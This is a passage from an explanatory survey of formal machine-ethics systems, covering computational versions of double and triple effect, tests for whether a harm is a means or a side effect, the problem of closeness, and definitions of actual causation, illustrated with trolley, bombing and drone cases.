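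Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add prevention, which they say seems indispensable for ethical reasoning. They expect it to be harder to define than it was in 2018 because events can now happen together and have alternative triggers. They also plan to bring back enabling; their example is someone who leaves a door open for a burglar.

The later papers therefore only partly answer Lindner and colleagues. In 2018, the group added counterfactual tests, but only for links that the syntactic rules had already found. In 2022, Sarmiento and colleagues rejected the but-for test altogether and cited HERA as an example of its use. The case of the two factories supports them, because the but-for test fails there. Prevention is different, because preventing a crash means stopping one that would otherwise have happened. A definition of prevention needs some way to establish that the crash would have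 happened, and the 2015 rules did not do this reliably.

Counterfactuals and event-based models are compatible. In *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, Liu and Belle (2025) define causes counterfactually within the situation calculus, another logic of actions and their effects. They report that their definition generalises naturally to the kind of cause that Batusov and Soutchanski defined without counterfactuals.

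## Double effect proved in the deontic cognitive event calculus

The programs described so far do not reason about what an agent believes or intends. HERA takes a list of intentions from the modeller, and Berreby and colleagues equate using a harm as a means with intending it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent beliefs, obligations and intentions in the logic itself and use a theorem prover to reach a verdict.

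### Beliefs and intentions as operators

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, contains the ordinary event calculus with its events and fluents. It adds operators that connect a statement to an agent and a time:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | Agent a desires at time t that φ |
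| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ |
| O(a, t, σ, φ) | In situation σ, agent a ought at time t to bring about φ |

Other operators cover perception, communication and common knowledge. One operator can contain another, so the logic can express that one agent believes that another knows something. The obligation operator includes the situation because simpler logics of "ought" lead to contradictions.

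Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ordinary first-order logic cannot handle these attitudes. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that Moe, who owns it, is the killer. These facts are consistent. But if "knows" is an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", since both refer to the same man. It then follows that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

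The same is true of intentions. Oedipus intended to kill an old man on the road, and the old man was his father, but he did not intend to kill his father.

Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids the faulty step by temporarily replacing each statement about an attitude with a plain symbol. For instance, "The agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes p, so the prover cannot substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" inside it. The program then alternates between an ordinary first-order prover and special rules for the operators.

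Under one of these rules, an agent intends φ if it has an obligation to bring about φ in situation σ, believes that it has this obligation, and believes that it is in σ. Other rules extend an agent's knowledge and beliefs to everything that follows from them, but no rule does this for intentions. So an agent that intends to save two people, and believes that only a push will save them, does not automatically intend the push.

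Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticise the logic programs of Berreby and colleagues and of Pereira and Saptawijaya for lacking such operators. The criticism matters little for trolley problems, where nobody is mistaken about who anyone is. In the simpler version of their own test for means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that everything has only one name, so the puzzle about Moe cannot arise.

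### The conditions in symbols

Informally, their principle of double effect has these conditions:

- The action is not forbidden.
- Its net utility exceeds some positive threshold.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

The last condition comes from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian. Earlier formal versions of double effect left it out, and the 2017 formula also omits it because the condition requires counterfactual reasoning.

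In the next table, Γ is the set of formulas that describe the case, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The action is α, and S and E are the sets of fluents that it starts and ends. The function μ(f, y) gives the utility of fluent f at time y, where y runs from the moment after the action to a time limit H, the horizon. The threshold is γ.

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) | The agent has no provable duty to refrain. |
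| F2 | Γ ⊢ Σ over y of [Σ μ(f, y) for f in S − Σ μ(f, y) for f in E] > γ | The net utility exceeds the threshold. |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for some good f in S, or I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for some bad f in E | The agent intends at least one good effect. |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad f in S, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for every good f in E | The agent does not provably intend any bad effect. |
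| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad b and good g | No bad effect is a means to a good one. |

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to", and F4 has three more versions for effects that consist in a fluent's not holding. (The printed F1 has a second negation sign, before the O. With that sign, a proof that the agent has no duty to refrain would count against the action, which contradicts the wording.)

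F3a is weaker than the informal condition, but a note in the text strengthens it by adding that F2 should still hold without the good effects that the agent does not intend. Suppose a bystander's action saves two people and kills a third, but the bystander intends to save only one of them. The intended good then equals the harm, so the action fails the strengthened condition.

F1 and F3b depend on the absence of a proof. If the modeller leaves out a prohibition or a malicious intention, the action passes. First-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can always establish that a proof does not exist.

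F2 adds up utilities over time, so the horizon affects the verdict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. This is true of F3b and F4, because an action has more moments at which it can fail them, but F2 can become easier to satisfy. If the total must exceed 0.5, an action with a net benefit of 0.1 per moment fails F2 over five moments and passes over six.

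### Removing a person to test for a means

To find out whether one effect is a means to another, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove the things involved in the first effect from the description of the case. Suppose that Γ proves that f holds at t₁ and that g holds at a later time t₂. Then f is a means to g if and only if

Γ without f's entities ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂).

"Γ without f's entities" contains only the formulas in Γ that mention none of the people or objects in f. (The printed formula keeps only the formulas that do mention them, contrary to the explanation in the text.) For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, the window would not break without the stone, so the throw is a means to the breakage.

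The test removes the whole person, not just the person's death, so in the footbridge case it removes the body that stops the trolley. Separating the collision from the death in the model therefore does not change the verdict, although it does in HERA and in Berreby and colleagues' system.

However, the test classifies too many effects as means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. If someone hits a window with a bat, for example, removing the entities involved in the hit also removes the window, so the window does not break.

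Medical treatment often has this form. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick for a day and then cures him. Without the patient there is no cure, so his sickness counts as a means to it, and double effect forbids the drug. A similar problem arises if a bystander bruises his hand on the switch and the modeller counts the bruise as a harm. The test removes the bystander, so nobody diverts the trolley, and the bruise counts as a means to the rescue.

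The result can also depend on how the modeller arranges the formulas. Suppose one formula in the footbridge case states both where the man is standing and where the trolley starts. Removing the man then also removes the trolley's starting point. Γ no longer proves that the two people on the track die, so the man's death does not count as a means. If the modeller splits that formula into two, the case stays the same, but the push is prohibited again.

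### The switch and the footbridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two people on the main track instead of five, and note that any number above one would do. The trolley moves one position per time step. P1 is at position 4 and P2 at position 5, so the trolley reaches them at times 4 and 5 if the agent does nothing. In the switch case, a third person, P3, is at position 3 of the side track. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the main track, where his body would stop the trolley.

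The modeller also writes into Γ an obligation for the agent, in this situation, to ensure that P1 and P2 do not die. The agent knows its situation and believes that it has this obligation, so the prover derives its intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they note that experimenters also explicitly tell people to save the group.

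The obligation doesn't mention P3, and nothing else in the model makes the agent intend his death. F3a and F3b therefore hold for both throwing the switch and pushing P3. Neither action is forbidden in itself, so F1 holds too.

A death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Taken literally, F2 would forbid throwing the switch, because P1 and P2 are alive throughout and the action does not end any deaths. F3a would also fail, since there would be no good effect to intend. Sarmiento and colleagues' 2022 definition has the same gap, because under it nothing causes the survival of people who were never dead.

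However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the action, so they presumably count a death as ended if it happens only without the action. The sum is then −1 − (−2) = 1 for each moment up to the horizon, which exceeds the threshold. The push gives the same result.

Only F4 distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case. Without P3 in the switch case, the trolley would still turn onto the side track and P1 and P2 would survive, so P3's death is a side effect. Without P3 in the footbridge case, the trolley would run on and kill P1 and P2, so P3's death is a means and double effect forbids the push.

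| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. All the steps together took about 4.2 seconds. F4 probably takes less time in the footbridge case because one harmful means is enough to reject an action, while permitting it requires checking every pair of good and bad effects.

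Each condition concerns what Γ proves, but the calculus has no formula for "this action satisfies double effect". It therefore cannot express that one agent knows or believes that another agent's action complies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to add this in an extended version.

### Triple effect and the loop case

Thomson's loop case is the switch case with a side track that curves back to the main one. The diverted trolley would reach the group from the other side if the body of the person on the side track did not stop it. Many people who accept throwing the switch in the ordinary case also accept it here. But the rescue now depends on hitting the one person, so double effect seems to forbid throwing the switch.

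Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why diverting the trolley may still be permissible. She distinguishes between doing something in order to cause an effect and doing it because the effect will occur. In one of her examples, a host gives a party so that everyone has fun, but would not give it unless the guests were going to feel indebted and help clean up. The host does not give the party in order to make them feel indebted. Likewise, the bystander in the loop case may turn the trolley because it will hit the one person, without intending the collision.

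Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing a harm to be a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. They write that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect through the condition on means. They seem to mean that F1 to F3 alone give triple effect, and that adding F4 gives the stricter double effect.

| Action | F1 to F3 | F4 | Triple effect | Double effect |
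|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the ordinary switch | Hold | Holds | Permitted | Permitted |
| Throw the switch in the loop case | Hold | Fails | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Push P3 off the bridge | Hold | Fails | Permitted | Forbidden |

They claim to have run the first computational simulations of the doctrine, but they simulated only the ordinary switch and push cases. The row for the loop case follows from their definitions. More seriously, the last row shows that without F4, nothing in the model forbids the push. The agent intends only to save P1 and P2, so this version of triple effect permits pushing P3, just as it permits diverting the trolley in the loop case.

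Kamm's doctrine depends on the person who pushes intending the collision and the person who throws the switch not intending it. The calculus could express that difference but has no rule for deriving it, so the modeller would have to add the intention to the footbridge case by hand.

### Building an agent or checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for the formula. Developers could build an agent in the calculus with double effect among its rules from the start, or add a layer that checks an existing system, much as a software verifier checks someone else's program. They suggest that the existing system could even be a neural network, provided it exposes its intentions and prohibitions.

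This information is necessary because behaviour and utilities are not enough to determine whether an action satisfies double effect. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. They have the same utilities and options, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other car's action satisfies double effect.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue against inferring intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, since they do not expect to succeed. They also conclude that nobody can check a complete black box. Asking such a system what it intends would make the check depend on the system's honesty.

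They sketch the checking layer for two kinds of system but implement it for neither. The first is a partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts to maximise reward without seeing the full state of the world. The process would need explicit goals to serve as intentions, and its states would have to be divided into separate facts so that the layer could distinguish good effects from bad ones.

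The second is a simple planner, whose goal already supplies the intention. For planners, the test for means relies instead on the order of the actions. The first effect counts as a means to the second if one action needs the first effect and a later action produces the second.

### The objection from separate goals and combinations

Lindner and colleagues use their tea-serving robot example to criticise this planner test for treating Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice's tea. The test relies on the order of the actions instead of checking whether part of the goal depends on the effect in question.

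Taken literally, the test also has the opposite fault. Bob's wish is not a means to his own tea, because the action that requires the wish is the one that produces the tea, not an earlier one. A plan that consists of a single push has no later action, so nothing in it counts as a means under the test, and F4 permits the push.

The original test, which removes people and objects, handles the tea example correctly if the modeller describes Bob and Alice in separate formulas. The robot still serves Alice when Bob is removed, so his wish is not a means to her tea.

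But that test considers only one effect at a time, whereas Lindner and colleagues try every combination. Suppose a bystander tips a bench with two people on it in front of a trolley that is about to kill five, and either body would stop it. If the modeller writes a separate formula for each person's fall, removing one person leaves the other in the trolley's path, so neither death counts as a means. The rescue saves five people and kills two, so double effect permits tipping the bench, although it forbids pushing a single person. A test that removed both people together would detect this overdetermination.

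Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had described their work on planners as preliminary. They do not appear to have published a reply to the objection.

### Adding the agent's regret

A second paper from the same year formalises the condition that the 2017 formula omits. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, divide it into two parts:

- The agent desires to be in a different situation, one that offers an action that is not forbidden and has no bad effects.
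- The agent believes that, in such a situation, it would not perform the harmful action.

The second part is a counterfactual. Ordinary "if" statements in logic are unsuitable for it because they are true whenever the "if" part is false. Since the agent is facing a dilemma, every statement beginning "if the agent were not facing a dilemma" would be true, whatever its conclusion.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead let the prover discard some of what it knows. Write φ ↪ ψ for "if φ were true, ψ would be true". Γ proves this if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. (The counterfactual also holds if φ contradicts itself.)

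One of their examples starts from two premises, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The program proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, by discarding the second premise and keeping the first.

However, the definition does not specify which premises to discard. If we discard the law and keep the premise that Socrates is human, we can also prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human. The paper claims that two counterfactuals with the same "if" part can always be combined. Here, that would give us that if Socrates were not mortal, he would be both human and not human. But the definition never allows a contradiction to follow from a consistent supposition, so the claim fails in the paper's own example.

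This also affects the agent's regret. If the agent believes that it will perform the harmful action, it can keep that belief while supposing a better situation. The prover can then derive both that the agent would act differently and that it would still perform the harmful action.

Deriving the desire for a different situation took about 0.78 seconds, and deriving the counterfactual belief took 8.378 seconds. The proofs use the premise that agents never perform forbidden actions and, outside dilemmas, choose an action with only positive effects. Any agent the modeller describes this way will believe that it would have acted better in better circumstances. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the formulas as a first attempt at describing a complex mental state.

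They also ran the prover on 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises. For each problem, the prover had to prove a true counterfactual, prove an ordinary conditional that holds only because its "if" part is false, and reject an absurd counterfactual.

| Task | Mean | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the true counterfactual | 2.496 s | 0.449 s | 11.14 s |
| Prove the ordinary conditional | 0.169 s | 0.089 s | 0.341 s |
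| Reject the absurd counterfactual | 19.7 s | 1.93 s | 120.67 s |

The true counterfactuals took about 15 times as long as the ordinary conditionals, because the program may have to try every subset of the premises. Fifteen premises have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The program must also check whether each subset it tries is consistent with the supposition. No procedure can always decide this in first-order logic, so the program searches for a contradiction up to a time limit and treats the subset as consistent if it finds none.

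The new conditional completes the list of conditions but does not change the test for means, so the bench and drug cases receive the same verdicts under F4 as before.

### Later work by the group

The group later studied disagreements between agents. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an artificial agent that has to solve an ethical problem using what several other agents have told it.

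The group does not seem to have published a new version of the double-effect formula in 2025 or 2026. Its laboratory at Rensselaer, the RAIR Lab (2023), lists moral dilemmas among its past projects.

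## Testing whether harm is a means or a side effect

A program that applies double effect or the do-no-instrumental-harm principle has to determine whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes a whole person from the model. Most other systems remove only the harm and check whether the good result still occurs. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya's early trolley program relied on a label for intentional killing, but they later built a test that removes only the harm.

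The test's result depends on where the model separates a harm from the event that produces it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It affects nearly every system described so far, and it can lead a system to permit a push that it would otherwise forbid.

### Abduction, intervention and prediction

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, evaluate a single counterfactual for each harm:

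If the harm had not occurred, the agent would not have achieved the goal.

Under the but-for test, a harm is a means if the goal would not have been achieved without it, and the action is then impermissible. Otherwise, the harm is a side effect and the action is permissible.

The model is a logic program, a list of rules of the form H ← B ("H if B"). A statement that no rule supports counts as false. Some statements, called abducibles, have no rules of their own, and the program may assume them in order to explain what happened. In the moral examples, the abducibles are the agent's actions.

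To evaluate the counterfactual, Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt a procedure by Judea Pearl and leave out its probabilities:

1. Abduction: the program takes as given that the harm occurred and the agent achieved the goal. It looks for assumptions that explain both and adds them to the model.
2. Action: the program intervenes on the harm. It adds the exception "not make_not(harm)" to every rule that produces the harm, then adds the fact "make_not(harm)". The harm is now false, and the other rules stay as they were.
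3. Prediction: the program works out what follows and checks whether the goal is still true.

In *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya add exceptions to the rules that produce the harm. Deleting those rules instead gives the same verdicts.

The first step matters when the facts have more than one explanation. Suppose a forest burns after a lightning strike. If a storm alone explains the fire, the forest would not have burned without the lightning. If someone was also having a barbecue among the dry leaves, the forest would have burned anyway. Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions, but they call this choice pragmatic. A program could instead require the counterfactual to hold under every explanation, or under at least one.

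### The counterfactual test on the switch and the footbridge

Pereira and Saptawijaya work through bombing cases and variants of the loop case. The switch and footbridge cases need only a few rules in the same notation. Here "side" means the trolley is on the side track, "man" means someone is standing on that track, "die" means the one man dies, and "save" means the five survive.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
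|---|---|---|
| Rules | side ← divert | die ← push |
| | save ← side | save ← die |
| | die ← side, man | |
| | man | |
| What happened | die, save | die, save |
| Explanation | divert | push |
| Rule with the exception | die ← side, man, not make_not(die) | die ← push, not make_not(die) |
| After the intervention | die is false, save is true | die is false, save is false |
| The man's death | Side effect | Means |
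| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

In the switch case, the trolley is still on the side track after the intervention, so the five survive. In the footbridge case, the only rule for "save" requires the man's death. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira attribute the same verdicts to double effect.

The bombing cases have the same two structures. A terror bomber attacks a civilian target, and the civilian deaths terrorise the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, which ends the war but also kills as many civilians nearby. Without the deaths, the war would go on in the first case but would still end in the second, so the program forbids terror bombing and permits tactical bombing.

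This test covers only double effect's condition that harm not be a means to the good, although Pereira and Saptawijaya present it as a test for double effect as a whole. The result does not depend on the number of deaths. If five people stood on the side track and one on the main track, the rules would have the same form, and the program would still permit diverting the trolley. In effect, the program applies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.

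The modeller also has to decide which harms to remove together. In one example, two allied countries bomb civilians, and the deaths caused by either country would be enough to end the war. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the bombing as the joint action of a single agent and remove both groups of deaths at once, so the program forbids the bombing. If the program removed one group at a time, the other would still end the war, and each group of deaths would count as a side effect.

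For triple effect, they add a second counterfactual, which tests whether the man is in the trolley's path because someone deliberately pushed him there. Their program therefore permits diverting the trolley in the loop case but forbids it if someone first has to push the man onto the loop. Without F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions do not distinguish between these two cases.

The prototype, QUALM, treats an intervention as a temporary change to the past. In the forest example, the fire happens at time 1. QUALM removes the lightning at time 1.01, checks at time 2 whether the forest burned, and can restore the lightning with a further update at time 1.02.

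In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya compare using counterfactuals with using constraints to rule out impermissible actions, which requires a carefully detailed model. With counterfactuals, they write, "we are not bound to have a subtle problem representation". The problem of closeness casts doubt on this claim.

In *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection, that Pereira and Saptawijaya's work on trolley problems offers no general method for ethical dilemmas. They also use counterfactuals for the switch, footbridge and loop cases, but in a logic designed to model human reasoning, where a statement without a rule is unknown instead of false. Actions consume and produce facts as if they were resources, and no state in the trolley cases contains more than six facts.

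### Means as something that leads to a good result

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, reduce double effect to three rules, on the decision itself, on ends and means, and on proportionality. They write the condition on means as follows:

For every bad fact p in the outcome, there is no good fact q in the outcome such that p ⊢ Fq.

The expression p ⊢ Fq means that p eventually brings about q in every possible future, where F is the temporal logic symbol for "eventually". In the footbridge case, the man's death brings about the survival of the five, so pushing him breaks the rule. It also breaks the rule about the decision itself, because Bonnemains and colleagues classify pushing as bad. They assume that the agent never wishes for a bad fact, and do not check whether such a fact is an end.

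Pereira and Saptawijaya's test identifies harms that are necessary for the goal, whereas this condition identifies harms that are sufficient for a good result, so the two can classify the same harm differently. When two countries bomb civilians and the deaths that each causes are sufficient to end the war, Bonnemains and colleagues' condition identifies both sets of deaths as means without considering them together. But if a body on the track stops the trolley only nine times out of ten, the man's death no longer saves the five in every possible future. It therefore does not count as a means, even if the pusher is relying on it.

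The condition also covers every good fact in the outcome, as HERA's condition 4 does, while Pereira and Saptawijaya consider only the agent's goal. Suppose the man on the side track is an organ donor, and his death saves a patient the bystander has never heard of. Bonnemains and colleagues' rule forbids throwing the switch, because a bad fact leads to a good one. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test permits it, since the five would survive without his death.

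Bonnemains and colleagues' worked examples also state directly which facts bring about which others, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's program derives these relations from its rules. The temporal operator alone cannot identify them. In the switch case, the five are alive in every future that follows the man's death, although his death does not save them.

The rule has an awkward result in Bonnemains and colleagues' own dilemma. A military drone can fly into the path of a missile that threatens civilians, or it can continue its mission and destroy a missile launcher that is about to target an ammunition factory. The loss of the drone is a bad fact and the means of saving the civilians, so double effect forbids the drone to protect them. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

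### The problem of closeness

Philippa Foot raised the problem in her 1967 paper on abortion and double effect. A fat man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping a party of explorers as the water rises. They could use dynamite to clear the exit and claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him, and that his death is a foreseen side effect. Foot thought defenders of double effect would be right to reject this excuse. They could reply that anything very close to what an agent aims at counts as part of the aim, but she pointed out that they would then need a criterion of closeness.

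The pusher in the footbridge case can make the same excuse, because saving the five requires the man's body on the track but not his death. If the man somehow survived the collision, the five would be just as safe and the pusher would be glad.

Jonathan Bennett applied the argument to terror bombing. The bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead. If they later came back to life, the plan would have worked just as well. So on a strict view of intention, the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths no more than the tactical bomber does.

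The counterfactual tests come very close to applying this strict view. They remove the death, keep everything else as unchanged as possible, and check whether the plan still works. It does if the model represents the death separately from the event that achieves the goal.

### Splitting "dead on track"

Lindner and colleagues' planning model of the footbridge case avoids the problem because it represents the man's fall and his death as one fact, "dead on the track". Deleting that fact leaves him on the bridge, so the model classifies his death as a means.

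Now suppose the modeller uses two variables for the man, one for his position and one for whether he is alive:

- *Push* moves him from the bridge to the track and kills him.
- *Advance* kills the five if he is still on the bridge.

The man's position has a utility of 0, and his death keeps its utility of −1. Both models give the same outcome if the bystander pushes and the same outcome if he does nothing. But deleting "dead" from the effects of the push now leaves the man alive on the track. The trolley still stops and the five survive, so the death is a side effect.

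| | One fact: "dead on the track" | Two facts: "on the track" and "dead" |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the harm | The man is on the bridge and the five die | The man is alive on the track and the five live |
| The man's death | Means | Side effect |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect, push worth −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
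| Double effect, push worth 0 | Forbidden | Permitted |

Do-no-harm forbids the push in both models, because the man would have lived if the bystander had not pushed him. Double effect still forbids it in the new model only because Lindner and colleagues give the act of pushing a utility of −1, which violates condition 1. If pushing is neutral, the plan satisfies all five conditions. The goal is good, the death is not a means, and the utilities in the final state add up to −1 + 5 = 4.

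In a more realistic model, the trolley would kill the man, not the push, but this does not restore the original verdict. Even if the test could delete effects of the trolley's movement, the man's body would still be on the track and the five would survive.

Separating the collision from the death changes the verdict of Pereira and Saptawijaya's program on the footbridge case, as it does HERA's, and the program permits the push. Following Bennett's argument, the program also permits terror bombing if the attack both kills the civilians and makes them appear dead, and their appearance is what terrorises the enemy, because the war would then end even if the civilians did not die.

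Their own program for the loop case avoids this result because it treats being hit by the trolley as the harm and does not mention death. Without the collision, the five die, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. If the modeller added the rule "die ← hit" and tested the death instead, the program would permit diverting it. The bombing programs test the deaths, and the procedure does not determine whether a modeller should test the death or the event that causes it.

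In the drone case, the finer description seems to give the better verdict. The drone protects the civilians by being in the missile's path, and its destruction results from that. Under this description, a counterfactual test classifies the destruction as a side effect, so the drone is allowed to protect them. A modeller therefore cannot solve the problem by always using the coarser description.

### What a repair would require

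The quickest fix is to classify the act itself as bad, as Lindner and colleagues and Bonnemains and colleagues do with pushing. This requires nothing new in the program, but the verdict then comes from the modeller's label instead of the test for means. The label also applies in every situation, so if pushing has a utility of −1, double effect forbids pushing someone out of the way of a trolley to save his life.

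Another option is to treat the useful event as a harm. If "on the track" has a utility of −1 in the split planning model, deleting it lets the five die, so the program counts it as a harmful means and forbids the push. However, being on the track is not always harmful. Suppose the trolley has a sensor and brakes for anyone on the line. Pushing the man onto the track would then save the five without hurting him, apart from the fall, but the program would still forbid it. The modeller can avoid this by including the collision as a separate fact and giving it the negative utility instead. That requires a judgement that being hit is bad in itself, whatever injuries follow.

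A program could instead use a criterion of closeness, as Foot suggested defenders of double effect would need. The modeller could list the pairs of facts that count as close, but would then be deciding the disputed cases by hand. A program could derive the list by counting a harm as close to a means whenever the means inevitably leads to it. This would count the death on the bridge as a means, but also the death in the switch case. In the switch program, "save" depends on the trolley being on the side track, which inevitably kills the man standing there, so the criterion would forbid throwing the switch.

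A narrower criterion would include only harms that the means constitutes, not harms that it causes. Blowing a man to pieces arguably constitutes killing him, so the cave explorers could no longer excuse his death as a side effect. The causal models described here represent only causes and effects, so a program would need a second kind of link between facts to apply this criterion. The criterion would probably not cover the death in the footbridge case, because someone hit by a trolley may die later or survive.

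Warren Quinn proposed a more radical repair in 1989. He gave up the requirement that the agent intend the harm itself. What matters in his version is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose, and whether they come to harm through being involved. As a rule for a program, an action would be impermissible if some fact or event x meets three conditions:

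- x involves a person.
- x is a means to the goal.
- x causes harm to that person.

The next table applies the rule to the cases above.

| Case | Means that involves the person | Resulting harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | None | None | Permitted |
| Footbridge | The man is on the track | His death | Forbidden |
| Footbridge with a sensor | The man is on the track | None | Permitted |
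| Terror bombing | The attack hits the civilians | Their deaths | Forbidden |
| Tactical bombing | None | None | Permitted |

The rule no longer depends on whether the pusher needs the man to die. To apply it, a program would have to record whom each fact involves, test neutral facts as possible means, and then test whether those means cause the harm. The modeller must also not count people as involved merely because an action harms them, or the rule would forbid throwing the switch.

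The verdict from Quinn's version still depends on how the case is modeled. In the split planning model, the push directly causes both the man's new position and his death. Deleting "on the track" leaves "dead" in place, so his position does not count as a cause of his death, and the rule permits the push. The rule forbids the push, as intended, only if the trolley kills him in the model because he is on the track.

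Like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, a literal version of Quinn's principle would forbid a drug that makes a patient sick before curing him. Quinn was concerned about people being forced to serve others' purposes, and a patient who agrees to treatment is not in that position. To make this exception, a program would need a record of who has consented to what, which none of these models contains.

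## The same hard cases under each definition of causation

The do-no-harm principle depends only on whether the action caused the harm, not on whether the harm was a means, so it avoids the problem of closeness. But the systems define causation differently, and the four cases below show the differences. In each, the agent acts, the victim dies, and the principle forbids the act if it caused the death.

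| Case | What happens | Structural equations |
|---|---|---|
| Two poisons | A cook poisons both a guest's soup and his wine. Either poison is enough to kill him. | dies := soup ∨ wine |
| Rockfall | The agent shoots a climber just before a rockfall would have killed him. | dies := shoot ∨ rockfall |
| Backup killer | The agent shoots a man whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. | backup := ¬shoot; dies := shoot ∨ backup |
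| Blocked rescue | The agent cuts a rope that a helper was about to throw to a swimmer. | rescue := ¬cut; drowns := ¬rescue |

### A finer definition of actual cause

HERA's but-for test is the simplest case of a more general definition by Halpern. Let X = x stand for one or more variables with their actual values. Then X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
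2. For some set W of other variables and some different values x′, φ becomes false if one sets X to x′ and holds the variables in W at their actual values w. In symbols, M ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant additions from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. If a cause contains several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

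If X is a single variable and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under the finer definition. Replacing the but-for test with the finer definition can therefore make the do-no-harm principle stricter but never more lenient.

This is the third version of the definition. The first two, which Halpern developed with Pearl, also let the variables in W take values they did not actually have, and as a result the original version counts too many things as causes. In one example, a man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. The original version counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The modified version does not, because it can hold variables fixed only at their actual values,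 and the second man did not fire.

### Two poisons from the same cook

HERA's but-for test changes one literal at a time. Suppose a guest's soup and wine are both poisoned. If "soup" becomes false, the wine still kills him, so poisoning the soup is not a but-for cause of his death. Poisoning the wine is not a but-for cause either, for the same reason. The do-no-harm principle therefore permits both acts, even though the guest dies.

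The problem disappears if the modeller treats the whole dinner as one action, with both poisons as its consequences. Setting "serve the dinner" to false then removes both, so serving the dinner is a but-for cause. But a robot that decides on each course separately still has the problem, because the soup is already poisoned by the time it considers the wine. HERA's interventions can set several literals at once, but its definition of a cause changes only one.

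The subset-deletion test for plans covers four versions of the dinner: both the soup and the wine are poisoned, only the soup is, only the wine is, or neither is. The guest survives in the last version, so his death was avoidable and the principle forbids the plan. This works because both acts belong to the same plan. If a second cook poisons the wine, his act is an exogenous event in the first cook's model, so deleting steps from the first cook's plan does not remove it. The test then permits the first cook to poison the soup and, by the same reasoning, the second cook to poison the wine.

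The 2015 system traces causal paths. An event in it occurs only if all its preconditions hold, so a modeller cannot list the two poisons as alternative triggers for the death. The modeller can instead let both acts establish one fluent, "poisoned", that triggers the death, which puts both acts on a causal path to it. The NESS test also counts both acts as causes, because it can treat the poisons as separate facts, each sufficient for the death on its own.

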